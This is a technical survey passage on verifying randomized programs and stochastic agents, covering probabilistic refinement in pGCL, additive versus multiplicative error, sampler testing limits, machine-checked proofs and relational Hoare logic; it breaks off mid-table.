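# Verifying Programs That Act at Random: Probabilistic Refinement, Verified Samplers and Stochastic Agents

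## Randomized agents as programs: specification, implementation and error

A stochastic agent is a decision-making program whose specification gives a probability for each action in each situation, rather than a single right action. Such agents are common in machine learning, where randomness makes a learner try options it has little data about. They also appear in work on AI safety, where randomness can limit how far an agent optimizes a flawed goal. Verifying a stochastic agent means showing that the running code takes actions with the specified probabilities, or close enough to them that the agent's guarantees still hold. The methods come from program logic, which dates from the 1960s, and from newer work on samplers, programs that return random values meant to follow a stated distribution.

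*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) sets out the usual formal picture. An agent and an environment interact in cycles, in each of which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. The history is the record of all cycles so far, and a policy is a function from histories to probability distributions over actions. A deterministic agent is the special case in which, for every history, one action has probability 1. A program that implements a policy normally reads the history, uses some random bits and returns one action, not the distribution. The distribution is a property of the code over all possible values of the random bits, and it cannot be observed directly.

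Three designs illustrate the idea. Thompson sampling, in its original form, applies to a repeated choice among options with unknown payoffs. The program draws one hypothesis at random from its posterior (the distribution over hypotheses after Bayes' rule has updated a prior on the data) and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning, the subject of *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), extends this to longer tasks by drawing a whole model of the environment at the start of each episode and following that model's best policy throughout the episode. A quantilizer picks at random from the top few percent of actions, ranked by expected utility, in some base distribution of acceptable behaviour. Jessica Taylor designed it, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, her employer at the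 time, summarized the design in *New paper* (2015).

### Proving an ordinary program correct

For programs without randomness the theory is mature. Apt and Olderog (2019), in *Fifty Years of Hoare's Logic*, trace it from a talk by Alan Turing in 1949 to the notation that Tony Hoare introduced twenty years later. A Hoare triple {P} S {Q} means that if the condition P holds before program S starts, then Q holds when S finishes. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. Hoare's own example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, with all variables ranging over the non-negative integers:

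```
{true}
r := x; q := 0;
while y ≤ r do r := r − y; q := 1 + q od
{r < y and x = r + y·q}
```

The proof relies on the equation x = r + y·q, which holds before the loop and after every pass through it. With x = 17 and y = 5, r takes the values 17, 12, 7 and 2 while q takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, and r + 5q equals 17 each time. When the loop stops, r is smaller than y, so q is the quotient and r the remainder. The argument covers every pair of inputs, which testing examples could not do. If y is 0, the loop never ends, but the triple still holds because it concerns only runs that finish, so termination needs a separate proof.

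Specifications often leave some behavior open. An implementation refines a specification when it meets every guarantee in the specification. In an example from Apt and Olderog, the specification requires only that x increase, and the assignment x := x + 42 refines it. Any larger program that relies only on x increasing can safely use the assignment. The specification does not refine the assignment, because adding 42 keeps an even number even and the specification does not guarantee this.

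Such proofs are long and tedious enough that people make mistakes in them, so researchers often write them in a proof assistant such as PVS or Isabelle/HOL, which checks each step against fixed rules of logic.

Randomness breaks the scheme because a postcondition must be true or false of a single final state. "The program goes left with probability 0.9" is neither, since a run can end on the left or on the right and both endings are compatible with the claim. In *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*, McIver and Morgan replace true-or-false conditions with numerical quantities and reason about their expected values. The expected value of a quantity is its probability-weighted average, found by multiplying its value at each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adding the results. If a quantity equals 1 on some set of outcomes and 0 elsewhere, its expected value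 is the probability of that set. Reasoning about expected values therefore covers probabilities too, and it supports a probabilistic form of refinement.

### Why testing falls short

Running the program many times and counting how often it takes each action is an alternative to proof, but it gives only estimates of the probabilities, which are worst for rare actions. A single run can expose a fault if the program takes an action that should have probability zero. It cannot show that the probabilities are right, because every permitted action is consistent with the specification.

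Suppose the specification gives an action a probability of one in a million and faulty code takes it ten times as often. For events this rare, the count in n independent draws follows a Poisson distribution almost exactly, and the chance of seeing none is e^(−m), where m is the expected number of occurrences.

- In 10,000 draws the faulty code produces the action 0.1 times on average. The chance that it never appears is 90%.
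- In 300,000 draws the faulty code produces it 3 times on average, and the chance of at least one appearance is 95%. But correct code also produces it at least once in 26% of such tests, so a sighting is weak evidence.
- In 1,000,000 draws the expected counts are 1 for correct code and 10 for faulty code. A tester who raises the alarm at six or more occurrences will wrongly accuse correct code about 0.06% of the time and miss the fault about 7% of the time.

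A tester needs about a million draws to detect a tenfold excess with reasonable confidence. Detecting a 10 percent excess at the same error rates would take more than two billion. Both figures are for one action after one history, and they assume the tester already knows which action to watch.

Test suites used in practice operate far below this scale. PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, keeps its sampler tests in the file *test distributions*. The standard check for discrete samplers takes 10,000 draws and accepts a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand. Values with an expected count of five or fewer go into one shared bucket, so an action with a probability below one in 2,000 gets no check of its own. The maintainers fix the random seeds to avoid sporadic false alarms, so rerunning an unchanged test repeats the same draws and adds no evidence. One much larger test takes 100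 million draws from a sampler that should output only 0 or 1, and checks that none is negative. Passing it supports, at 95% confidence, an upper bound of about 3 in 100 million on the probability of a negative value, but doesn't prove that the probability is zero.

A tester who does not know where a sampler's fault lies has to cover all the outcomes. Tests based on plain independent draws often need a number of samples polynomial in the number of outcomes, according to *Instance Dependent Testing of Samplers using Interval Conditioning* (Bhattacharyya, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025). For samplers that choose among combinations of many variables, the number of outcomes is commonly exponential in the number of variables (*On Testing of Samplers*, 2020).

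Conditional sampling, in which the tester makes the sampler draw from a chosen subset of outcomes, avoids part of this problem. Suppose two actions should each have a probability of one in a million, and the tester restricts the draws to that pair. If one action is ten times too likely, the expected even split becomes ten to one, which shows within a few dozen draws. The method in *On Testing of Samplers* needs a number of samples that does not grow with the number of outcomes, provided that the tester can easily compute the intended ratio between the probabilities of any two outcomes. However, samplers do not ordinarily accept requests to draw only from a given subset. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had to build that facility for one family of samplers, those that turn a uniform random number into the target distribution by inverting a formula.

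Proof avoids the counting problem because it works on the program's text, where a rare branch is as easy to see as a common one. Until recently, proofs were difficult even for short samplers. In *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants*, Zilken, Batz and colleagues (2025) gave Hoare-style proofs for the Fast Dice Roller and the Fast Loaded Dice Roller. Both had resisted formal verification because their loops are intricate and the proof has to hold for every choice of input parameters.

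### Two measures of error

If code does not match its specification exactly, one has to say how far off it is. Two measures matter here, and they can disagree completely. Consider an agent with three actions:

| Action | Specification | Code | Code ÷ specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Wait | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |
| Reverse | 0.01 | 0.03 | 3.00 |

The additive error, or total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event (a set of actions). Here it is 0.02, for the event "reverse". It also equals half the sum of the absolute differences for the individual actions, (0.02 + 0 + 0.02)/2. The multiplicative error is the largest ratio between the two distributions' probabilities for the same event. Here it is 3. *Property Testing for Differential Privacy* (Gilbert and McMillan, 2018) instead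 takes the logarithm of this ratio, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues measure how far the ratio is from 1, which would make the error 2 in this example.

The specification could instead require the agent to advance with probability 0.9, wait with probability 0.1 and never reverse. Code that advances with probability 0.9, waits with probability 0.099999 and reverses with probability 0.000001 then has an additive error of one in a million. Its multiplicative error is infinite, because multiplying 0 by a finite factor cannot give 0.000001.

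The relevant error measure depends on what the agent's guarantee is about. An additive error of δ changes the expected value of any quantity between 0 and M by at most δM, which is enough for a guarantee about bounded rewards. For example, Leike and colleagues prove that, with rewards between 0 and 1 and suitably normalized discounting, the values of two policies differ by at most the additive error between the policies' distributions over future histories.

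A small additive error does not limit the increase in expected cost when costs are unbounded. If reversing costs a billion, the expected cost from reversing in the second example is 1,000 under the code and zero under the specification. A multiplicative bound would have ruled this out. If no action is more than k times as likely under the code as under the specification, then the expected value of any non-negative cost is at most k times as large, however extreme the cost. The guarantee for quantilizers has this form. For an agent that picks from the top 10% of actions, MIRI gives it as an expected cost of at most ten times that of the base distribution. A sampler that occasionally picks actions with zero probability under the base distribution voids the guarantee, even if its additive error is tiny.

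Errors also build up. Over T choices, additive errors of δ each can add up to Tδ, and factors of k each can multiply up to k^T. Code that reverses with a one-in-a-million chance at each choice has a 63% chance of reversing at least once in a million choices.

Something close to the second example has happened in practice. In the forum thread *Bad behavior of `.multinomial()` function?*, a PyTorch user described a model that was supposed never to repeat an action. The user's code set the probability of used actions to zero, but the library's sampler still picked them, with a reported frequency of 0.00043. The first person to reply ran the code and saw no bad draws, but another user reproduced the fault on two machines with version 0.3 of the library. The fault occurred on graphics processors and depended on the range of the scores behind the probabilities. A range of 10 triggered it, while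 1 and 100 did not. Version 0.4 included a fix, but it was incomplete.

Testing is also much weaker for the multiplicative measure. Pure differential privacy, a property of programs that release statistics about people, requires that changing one person's record change the probability of any output by at most a fixed factor. Gilbert and McMillan proved that a tester who can only query the program and see its outputs can never verify this. If the definition allows some additive slack, a finite number of queries is enough, though the number grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible outputs. A description of the intended distributions helps with the pure form too, but the number of queries needed then grows at least as fast as 1/β, where β is the smallest probability of any output. If β is zero, the description doesn't help.

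### Specification, code and machine

Whether a stochastic agent behaves acceptably depends on whether its specification is good, whether its code follows that specification, and whether the random bits and the machine satisfy the proof's assumptions. Answering one of these questions does not answer the others.

A program can correctly implement a bad specification. MIRI notes that a quantilizer depends strongly on the choice of base distribution, and that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling eventually performs optimally on average, but their theorem assumes that the true environment is among the hypotheses considered, which inspecting the code cannot confirm.

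The PyTorch fault falls under the question about code, because the user's intended distribution was clear and sensible but the sampler did not follow it. Program logics and verified samplers address this question with proofs that depend on a trusted base, meaning everything the proof assumes and does not check. The trusted base usually includes the compiler, the hardware and the source of random bits. Proofs about samplers often assume a stream of independent, perfectly fair bits, but McIver and Morgan remark that perfectly fair coins do not exist in nature.

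Hardware can fall well short of that ideal. In October 2025 AMD disclosed that on its "Zen 5" processors the instruction RDSEED, which supplies hardware random values, could return 0 too often while signalling success. The defect affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms but not the 64-bit form. A sampler proved correct would still have produced the wrong distribution if it drew its bits from the defective forms. One of the workarounds AMD suggested was to treat every 0 as a failure and try again. A 16-bit request can then return only 65,535 of the 65,536 possible values. Even if those values are equally likely, the additive error against a uniform source is 1 in 65,536, and the multiplicative error is infinite because the patched source never returns 0.

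## Specifying a nearly fair coin: the probabilistic guarded command language

Because no real coin is perfectly fair, McIver and Morgan specify a coin that is "within 1% of being fair":

```
(c := heads 0.49⊕ c := tails)  ⊓  (c := heads 0.51⊕ c := tails)
```

The operator p⊕ denotes a random choice, which runs the program on its left with probability p and the one on its right with probability 1 − p. The operator ⊓ denotes a demonic choice, which the specification leaves open. An implementer may take either side, or vary the choice from run to run, so a user can rely only on what holds in the worse case. The user of this coin knows only that the probability of heads is between 0.49 and 0.51.

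McIver and Morgan compare mixing the two kinds of choice to a board game. Each square holds some face-down cards, and each card lists possible next squares. The player picks a card, then rolls a die to select one of the squares listed on it. A player who wants a guarantee has to assume the worst card every time, but can rely on the die's probabilities.

Both signs belong to pGCL, the probabilistic guarded command language. It adds random choice to Edsger Dijkstra's guarded command language of the 1970s, which already had demonic choice. Dexter Kozen's logic for random programs, from the early 1980s, had no demonic choice. Its specifications therefore could not leave a decision open for an implementation to settle, so it had no useful notion of refinement.

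### Computing what a program guarantees

The meaning of a pGCL program P is a function that maps each post-expectation F to a weakest pre-expectation wp(P, F). F gives every final state a non-negative number, such as a reward, and wp(P, F) gives every initial state the average of F that P guarantees from there. When F takes only the values 0 and 1, this average is the guaranteed probability of ending in a state where F is 1.

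| Program | Weakest pre-expectation of F |
|---|---|
| abort | 0 |
| skip | F |
| x := E | F with E in place of x |
| P; Q | wp(P, wp(Q, F)) |
| P p⊕ Q | p·wp(P, F) + (1 − p)·wp(Q, F) |
| P ⊓ Q | the smaller of wp(P, F) and wp(Q, F) |
| if B then P else Q | wp(P, F) where B holds, wp(Q, F) elsewhere |
| while B do P od | the least X that equals wp(P, X) where B holds and F elsewhere |

The program abort may do anything, including never stopping, and skip does nothing. The rule for loops is an equation because the value of a loop that has not yet stopped equals its value after one more pass. The equation can have several solutions, called fixed points. The least fixed point gives the value 0 to runs that never stop.

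Let F be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The expected value of F is 0.49 on the left side of the demonic choice and 0.51 on the right, so the guaranteed probability of heads is 0.49. The guaranteed probability of tails is also 0.49. These add up to 0.98 rather than 1 because the left side is worse for heads and the right side is worse for tails. If F is instead 10 for heads and 4 for tails, its expected values are 6.94 on the left and 7.06 on the right, so the guarantee is 6.94.

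If the coin is tossed twice, the two results match with a guaranteed probability of 0.49. Working backwards, we find that the second toss matches any given first result with at least this probability, and the first toss can't change a constant. Two tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias would match with a probability of at least 0.5. The guarantee here is lower because the demonic choice in the second toss may depend on the first result, setting the probability of heads to 0.49 after heads and 0.51 after tails. The specification therefore covers sources of bits whose bias drifts or depends on their past output, but it gives weaker guarantees than one would want for a coin known to be stable.

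A demonic choice can depend on earlier random results but not on later ones. In *Probabilistic guarded commands mechanized in HOL*, Hurd, McIver and Morgan (2005) used a proof assistant to check this for an example in which a fair coin sets one variable to 0 or 1 and a demonic choice sets the other. The guaranteed probability that the variables end up equal is 0 if the coin flip comes first and 1/2 if the demonic choice does.

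Guaranteed lower bounds suit rewards. If the program always terminates, they also give an upper bound on the probability of something bad, which is one minus the lower bound on the probability of avoiding it. This subtraction does not work for the average of a cost that has no upper limit. Bounding that average from above requires interpreting demonic choice as the larger of the two values, which some newer tools allow.

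### Refinement

A program Q refines a program P if wp(P, F) ≤ wp(Q, F) for every post-expectation F and every initial state. Q then guarantees an average value of F at least as high as P does.

McIver and Morgan work through an example with a much wider tolerance than the coin's. The specification sets x to −y with a probability between 1/3 and 3/4, and to +y otherwise:

```
(x := −y 1/3⊕ x := +y)  ⊓  (x := −y 3/4⊕ x := +y)
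```

A fair choice between −y and +y should refine this, and the proof takes one line. For any post-expectation F, write A for its value when x is −y and B for its value when x is +y. Then

A/2 + B/2 = 3/5·(A/3 + 2B/3) + 2/5·(3A/4 + B/4).

The left-hand side is the pre-expectation of the fair choice, and the two brackets on the right are the pre-expectations of the two sides of the specification. The specification guarantees the smaller of these two, and a weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one, so the fair choice refines the specification. The weights come from solving w/3 + (1 − w)·3/4 = 1/2, which gives w = 3/5.

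Weights of this kind exist for every probability from 1/3 to 3/4, and for no probability outside that range. If some code picks −y with probability 0.8 and y is not 0, then x ends up as +y with probability 0.2, but the specification guarantees at least 0.25. By the same argument, code that implements the nearly fair coin can give heads any probability from 0.49 to 0.51, but not 0.52, because that would leave only 0.48 for tails.

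Refinement would be simpler to check if one could compare programs only by the probability of each set of final states, using post-expectations with no values except 0 and 1. McIver and Morgan warn that this is unsound once demonic choice is present, because it treats some different programs as the same. Here are two small agents for which it goes wrong:

```
A:   wait  ⊓  (advance 1/2⊕ reverse)
B:   (advance ⊓ wait)  1/2⊕  (reverse ⊓ wait)
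```

Agent A either waits or tosses a fair coin between advancing and reversing. Agent B tosses the coin first. On heads it may advance or wait, and on tails it may reverse or wait. The two agents guarantee the same probability for every set of actions. Both guarantee 1/2 for "advance or wait" and for "reverse or wait". Neither guarantees a nonzero probability for a single action or for "advance or reverse".

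Suppose that a later part of the program turns the action into a win or a loss. Advancing wins, reversing loses, and waiting leaves the result to a second fair coin. With agent A, the chance of winning is exactly 1/2, whichever way the demonic choice goes. With agent B, it can fall to 1/4, when heads leads to waiting and tails to reversing. Replacing A with B because of the matching probabilities would therefore halve the whole program's guaranteed chance of winning. The post-expectation that assigns 1 to advancing, 1/2 to waiting and 0 to reversing distinguishes the agents before any later code runs, because its guaranteed average is 1/2 for A and 1/4 for B.

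### Sets of distributions

Hurd and colleagues describe a pGCL program as a relation between each initial state and one or more output distributions. A program without demonic choice has one output distribution per initial state, and each demonic choice can add more. For each initial state, wp(P, F) is the lowest expected value of F under any of that state's output distributions.

The program for the nearly fair coin lists two distributions, but the fair coin and every other coin between those two also refine it, so the acceptable distributions form the whole interval from 0.49 to 0.51. Adding mixtures of the listed distributions never changes a guarantee, because an average is never below the lowest value it averages. A set that contains all mixtures of its members is called convex. A demonic program therefore corresponds to a convex set of distributions, and the program guarantees the lowest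 expected value in that set.

On this view, Q refines P if Q's set of distributions lies inside P's, because Q's lowest average then can't be below P's. The converse holds if both programs always terminate and there are finitely many final states. If Q allows a distribution outside P's set, then by a standard theorem on convex sets some post-expectation has a lower average under that distribution than under any P allows, so Q does not refine P. Agent A's set is a line segment from "always wait" to "advance or reverse with equal probability". Agent B's set is a parallelogram that contains the segment, so A refines B but B doesn't refine A. The probabilities of sets of actions depend only on how far each shape extends in a few fixed directions, and they don't distinguish the agents because the two shapes extend equally far in all of them.

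McIver and Morgan characterize the functions that arise in this way. The central condition is that the guarantee for a sum of two rewards is at least the sum of the separate guarantees. They call a slightly more general form of this condition sublinearity and point to work by Halpern and Pucella on similar properties. Hurd and colleagues mention a different approach, which drops demonic choice and takes intervals of probability as basic. Agents A and B give identical intervals for every set of actions, so intervals alone would not distinguish them.

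Convex sets also appear when the designer, rather than an adversary, makes the open choices. Verscht, Mertens and colleagues (2026), in *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs*, consider a robot that must reach a goal. A fast move covers two units of distance and has a 30% chance of causing a failure, while a slow move covers one unit and has a 5% chance. Each move takes one unit of time, and the time budget equals the distance. For a distance of 5, moving slowly until the last move gives an 86% chance of success and leaves 1.29 units of time on average. Moving fast throughout lowers the chance of success to 49% but leaves 2.81 units on average.

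A designer who wants about 74% and 2.09 units can't get them from any fixed plan. The robot has to toss a biased coin at the start, following the slow plan with probability 0.4 and otherwise a plan that is fast only on the first and last moves. So some goals require the specification to be a random policy, even when the robot has nothing to learn and no adversary to evade. Verscht and colleagues compute the set of reachable combinations from the program's text, assuming that the designer resolves the open choice to maximize the result. They checked all their theorems in the proof assistant Lean, using a formalization they developed with a language model.

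### Building a bias from fair bits

A sampler usually has fair bits, or something close to them, and needs other probabilities. This short program from the preface of McIver and Morgan's book produces any probability p from 0 to 1:

```
x := p;
while (fair bit = 1) do
    x := 2x;
    if x > 1 then x := x − 1 fi
od
```

The claim is that the program ends with x > 1/2 with probability exactly p. Let F be 1 if x > 1/2 and 0 otherwise. Because a fair bit decides whether the loop continues, its pre-expectation X has to satisfy

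X(x) = 1/2·X(x after one pass) + 1/2·F(x).

One pass turns x into 2x if x is at most 1/2, and into 2x − 1 if it is larger. The function X(x) = x solves the equation. For x up to 1/2, the right-hand side is 1/2·2x + 0, which is x, and for larger x it is 1/2·(2x − 1) + 1/2, which is also x. No other bounded function solves it, because if two bounded solutions differ by at most D, the equation implies that they differ by at most D/2, then D/4, and so on, so they must be equal. The loop therefore guarantees x > 1/2 with a probability equal to the starting value of x, which the first assignment sets to p.

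With p = 0.3, x takes the values 0.3, 0.6, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 and so on. The loop stops at these values with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, 1/32 and 1/64. The values above 1/2 contribute 1/4 + 1/32 + 1/64 + …, and the total approaches 0.3. The program reads the binary digits of p and returns one of them at random. It uses two bits on average, whatever p is. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the doubling and the subtraction are both exact, so the only rounding is in p. The nearest double-precision number to 0.3 is off by about 10⁻¹⁷.

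A choice among N equally likely values takes more work when N is not a power of two. McIver and Morgan, in *Abstraction and refinement in probabilistic systems*, use this problem to show what refinement contributes to a proof. For N = 6, an inner loop combines three fair bits into a number k from 0 to 7. An outer loop repeats the inner one until k is below 6. The proof first establishes that the inner loop returns each number from 0 to 7 with probability at least 1/8, then relies only on this fact.

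Suppose that the final k is 4 with probability 1/6 whenever the outer loop is about to make a pass. Of the eight equally likely results of the pass, one is a 4 and five are other acceptable numbers. The remaining two lead to another pass, where the chance is 1/6 again. The total is (1 + 2/6)/8 = 1/6, so the assumption is consistent. The chance that the loop is still running after many passes shrinks to zero, so it stops with probability 1. The argument about the outer loop doesn't depend on the inner loop's code, so any other inner loop with the same guarantee can replace it without a new proof. In a later paper, McIver and Morgan use refinement steps of this kind to derive a fair-coin program for any given discrete distribution.

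### Exact distributions leave no room

The rules of pGCL give lower bounds, so the proof shows only that each of the six values has probability at least 1/6. But the six probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, so each must be exactly 1/6. By the same reasoning, lower bounds on the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes are exact whenever they sum to 1.

Let P be a program that, from a given initial state, terminates with probability 1 and has a single output distribution d. Then every program that refines P has d as its only output distribution from that state.

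For the proof, suppose that Q refines P, and let e be any output distribution that Q allows. For any final state s, let F be 1 at s and 0 everywhere else. P guarantees an average of d(s) for F, and Q must guarantee at least as much, so e(s) ≥ d(s). The numbers d(s) add up to 1 and the numbers e(s) add up to at most 1, so no e(s) can be larger than d(s). Therefore e equals d.

McIver and Morgan call such programs maximal in the refinement order. This requires termination. If P ran forever with probability 0.1, the numbers d(s) would add up to only 0.9, and Q could distribute the remaining 0.1 in any way.

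This makes it easier to prove an exact distribution, because lower bounds on single outcomes are enough. But it also makes exact specifications very strict. The agent in the earlier example should advance with probability 0.90, wait with probability 0.09 and reverse with probability 0.01. Code that reverses with probability 0.03 fails to refine that specification, as it should. Code whose probabilities are off by 10⁻¹⁷ also fails, and refinement provides no way to distinguish this smaller error from the larger one.

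One option is to assume perfectly fair bits and prove exactness under that assumption, which makes the fairness of the bits part of the trusted base. A proof that accounts for inexact bits or rounding must include some tolerance, either in the specification, as a set of distributions, or in the refinement relation.

### Where to put the tolerance

McIver and Morgan put the tolerance into the specification. They would say that a coin refines one that is within 5% of being fair, rather than that it refines a fair coin with probability 95%. Their main reason is simplicity. An implementation either refines a specification or it doesn't, and demonic choice, which the language needs anyway, already expresses the tolerance. Refinement is still set inclusion, so all the usual laws still hold, including the one that allows part of a program to be refined on its own. They add that exact probabilities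 are unknown in most real applications, so a specification with a tolerance is more accurate.

For the three-action agent, such a specification could look like this, with the sign @ giving the probability of each branch:

```
advance @ 0.89  |  wait @ 0.09  |  (advance ⊓ wait ⊓ reverse) @ 0.02
```

The specification leaves the last 2% of the probability open. It allows the intended distribution, and also one in which the agent never reverses. No allowed distribution gives reversing a probability above 0.02, so the additive error against the intended distribution is at most 0.02 and the multiplicative error is at most 2. Deleting "reverse" from the last branch specifies an agent that must never reverse, and no code with any chance of reversing, however small, refines it. A specification can thus set the tolerance separately for each action. The set of distributions that a quantilizer allows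 is another example of such a tolerance.

Placing the tolerance in the relation means keeping the exact distribution as the specification and attaching a number to refinement. McIver and Morgan acknowledge that others have done this and that it can make good sense even when the specification's probabilities are exact. It is convenient in practice because theorems about Thompson sampling or posterior sampling concern exact distributions, so the specification can be the same distribution that appears in the theorem. The size of the error is often unknown until someone analyzes the code, and a number on the relation can change without changing the specification. With thousands of possible outputs, stating one number is also much easier than writing out a set as demonic choices. Approximate relational proofs, which compare two programs directly, work this way.

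For a single step, the methods differ only in how they record the error, since code has an additive error of at most δ exactly when it refines the set of all distributions within δ of the intended one. Over many steps, they can give very different bounds. For example, the chance of ten heads in ten tosses of a fair coin is 0.00098. With the nearly fair coin as specification, the rules of pGCL give a range from 0.49¹⁰ to 0.51¹⁰, or about 0.0008 to 0.0012. Adding up an additive error of 0.01 per toss gives 0.00098 plus or minus 0.1, which is too wide to be useful for such a rare event. A multiplicative error gives a much tighter bound, since a factor of 1.02 per toss compounds to 1.22 and gives the same upper limit as pGCL, 0.0012.

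So the set is the better choice when a guarantee concerns rare events or hard limits and the specification is short enough to write down. A numbered relation is more convenient when rewards are bounded and the number of steps is moderate, because an additive error then has little effect and the theory supplies the exact distribution.

Either kind of tolerance has a drawback when an agent's randomness is meant to hide something. Cock (2012), in *Verifying Probabilistic Correctness in Isabelle with pGCL*, considers a program that stores a secret bit and then sets a public variable to 0 or 1 by a demonic choice. Copying the secret into the public variable is a valid refinement of this program, but it would not be if the choice were fair and random, because an implementer can settle a demonic choice but not a random one.

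The nearly fair coin lies in between, since an implementation may toss heads with probability 0.49 when the secret is 0 and 0.51 when it is 1. A single toss then reveals almost nothing, but an observer who counts heads over 10,000 tosses would guess the secret correctly about 98% of the time. A designer who needs secrecy has to state it as a separate requirement or forbid the coin's bias from depending on the secret.

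### Machine-checked versions of pGCL

Several groups have formalized pGCL in proof assistants, including Hurd and colleagues, who used HOL4. Their main theorem is that every pGCL command satisfies sublinearity and the other general conditions on pre-expectations. The proof took 800 lines of script, and loops were the hardest part. They used the formalization to build a tool that takes an annotated program, works out what remains to be proved, and proves as much of it as it can.

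Hurd and colleagues applied the tool to Rabin's mutual-exclusion algorithm, in which processors use random numbers to elect a leader. The voting stage should produce a unique leader with probability at least 2/3, however many processors take part. They verified this for a sequential version of the algorithm, assuming but not proving that it terminates.

Cock's version, for Isabelle/HOL, represents programs directly as functions on ordinary real-valued functions, so Isabelle's existing automation for arithmetic applies to them. But the user has to prove, for each program, some side conditions that a more restrictive representation would guarantee once and for all. Isabelle proves most of these automatically. Cock tested the system on the Monty Hall game, where the host's decisions are demonic, and proved that a contestant who stays with the original door wins with probability at least 1/3,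 and one who switches with at least 2/3.

The rules in both mechanizations compute pre-expectations backwards. Both rely on paper proofs, rather than machine-checked ones, that the results agree with the output distributions of a program running forwards.

The Isabelle version was intended for real systems software. The L4.verified project had proved that seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system), meets its specification, but that proof concerns nondeterministic programs without probabilities. Cock showed how to embed such programs in pGCL, which turns theorems already proved about the kernel into theorems about guaranteed averages. He proposed applying this to a randomized scheduler, the component that decides which task runs next. In seL4 the scheduler is small and runs after all other code that changes the system's state, so the existing proof could stay unmodified.

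Cock (2014), in *Leakage in trustworthy systems*, then verified such a scheduler, an implementation of lattice scheduling, which is a known countermeasure against leaks through the processor's cache. The scheduler uses randomness to make sure that no task waits forever. Cock proved this property and a probabilistic form of non-leakage in a refinement framework compatible with the one for seL4. The result covers only the scheduler, and joining it to the kernel's own proof would be a further step. A scheduler that picks the next task at random is a small stochastic agent, and an unusually practical program to verify in pGCL. The same work also connects the refinement order with standard measures of vulnerability to guessing attacks. *pGCL for Isabelle* (Cock, 2025) documents a more recent state of the theory, which treats loops that are guaranteed to terminate separately from loops that terminate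 probabilistically.

### Automatic verifiers

A person guides the proof in a proof assistant, whereas Caesar, a verifier for probabilistic programs, does most of the proof automatically using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas with arithmetic can be true. For a loop, Caesar either unrolls it until the pre-expectation stops changing or checks a bound by a form of induction. Like the proof assistants' versions, it works on programs in a language close to pGCL, so someone still has to show that the deployed code behaves like the verified program.

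The expression for a pre-expectation can become very large. Basgöze, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams*, give the example of a program that walks through an array and, at each positive entry, sets a variable x to 0 with probability 1/2. The expected final value of x depends only on how many entries are positive, but writing it as a list of cases takes 2ᴺ cases for an array of N entries.

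Their tool, DDSolve, stores a pre-expectation as a diagram in which cases with the same continuation share one copy of it. For the array program, the diagram grows with the square of N. DDSolve also calls an SMT solver to remove branches that can never occur. For a loop that counts heads and tails until either count reaches 40, this pruning reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

In the benchmarks, DDSolve extended verification of a distributed protocol from 5 participants to 25, and of array programs from 5 entries to hundreds. On the harder problems, it often ran 5 to 16 times as fast with 24 processor threads as with one. Caesar still did better in some cases. It solved most of its own original benchmarks within a tenth of a second, less time than DDSolve needs to start. In two induction tasks, a few pruning operations greatly slowed DDSolve, and in an array program called RShift,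 the pruning failed.

Rabin's mutual-exclusion protocol is also among these benchmarks, so the two styles of proof can be compared on it. DDSolve needs a separate run for each number of participants, while the HOL4 proof covers any number but took expert labor. The automatic tools also have trouble with programs that a sampler's author might well write. Basgöze and colleagues rewrote nested loops by hand as single loops for the induction tasks, and the program for uniform choice from fair bits has nested loops. When pre-expectations contain products of variables, some pruning steps often require too much computation to be practical.

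## Comparing two randomized programs: couplings and relational Hoare logic

The rules of pGCL calculate averages for one program at a time, but many verification tasks don't require calculating averages. The specification of a sampler is often itself a program, short enough that its distribution is obvious, and we need to prove that the longer or faster program we will run has the same distribution. Relational program logics let us prove this by stepping through both programs together. They rely on couplings, which probability theorists used long before these logics existed.

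### Couplings and liftings

A coupling of two distributions is a joint distribution over pairs in which the first member, viewed alone, follows the first distribution and the second member, viewed alone, follows the second. Two fair coins have many couplings. The coins always agree in one, always disagree in another, and are independent in a third.

As Hsu (2017) explains in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*, a proof that two programs have the same output distribution may assume any convenient correlation between their random draws, because the correlation does not affect either program's own distribution. For two draws from the same uniform distribution, every bijection f (a one-to-one matching of the values) gives a coupling in which the second draw is f(v) whenever the first is v.

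Let R be a relation between outcomes. The lifting of R relates two distributions if they have a coupling in which every pair with positive probability satisfies R. The most important case is when R is equality. If a coupling gives positive probability only to pairs of the form (a, a), then the probability of (a, a) is the probability of a under both distributions, so the distributions are the same. Conversely, every distribution has such a coupling with itself.

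Other relations give inequalities. If two agents have a coupling in which the second reverses whenever the first does, then the first agent's probability of reversing is at most the second's.

A coupling can also measure error. Under any coupling, the probability that the two members differ is at least the additive error, and for some coupling it equals that error. The three-action agent's code advances with probability 0.88 instead of the specified 0.90, and reverses with probability 0.03 instead of 0.01. In the best coupling, the specification and the code both advance with probability 0.88, both wait with probability 0.09 and both reverse with probability 0.01. With the remaining probability of 0.02, which is the additive error, the specification advances and the code reverses.

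### The rules of pRHL

Barthe, Grégoire and Zanella-Béguelin introduced probabilistic relational Hoare logic (pRHL) in 2009 to verify cryptographic proofs. Its judgments have the form {Φ} c ~ d {Ψ}, where c and d are programs and Φ and Ψ are relations between their states. A subscript shows which program a variable belongs to, so x₁ = x₂ means that x has the same value in both. The judgment means that if Φ relates two initial states, then the lifting of Ψ relates the output distributions of c and d from those states. If Ψ is x₁ = x₂, then x has the same distribution after both programs. Hsu and coauthors later observed that a pRHL proof constructs a coupling step by step.

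| Rule | Conclusion | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
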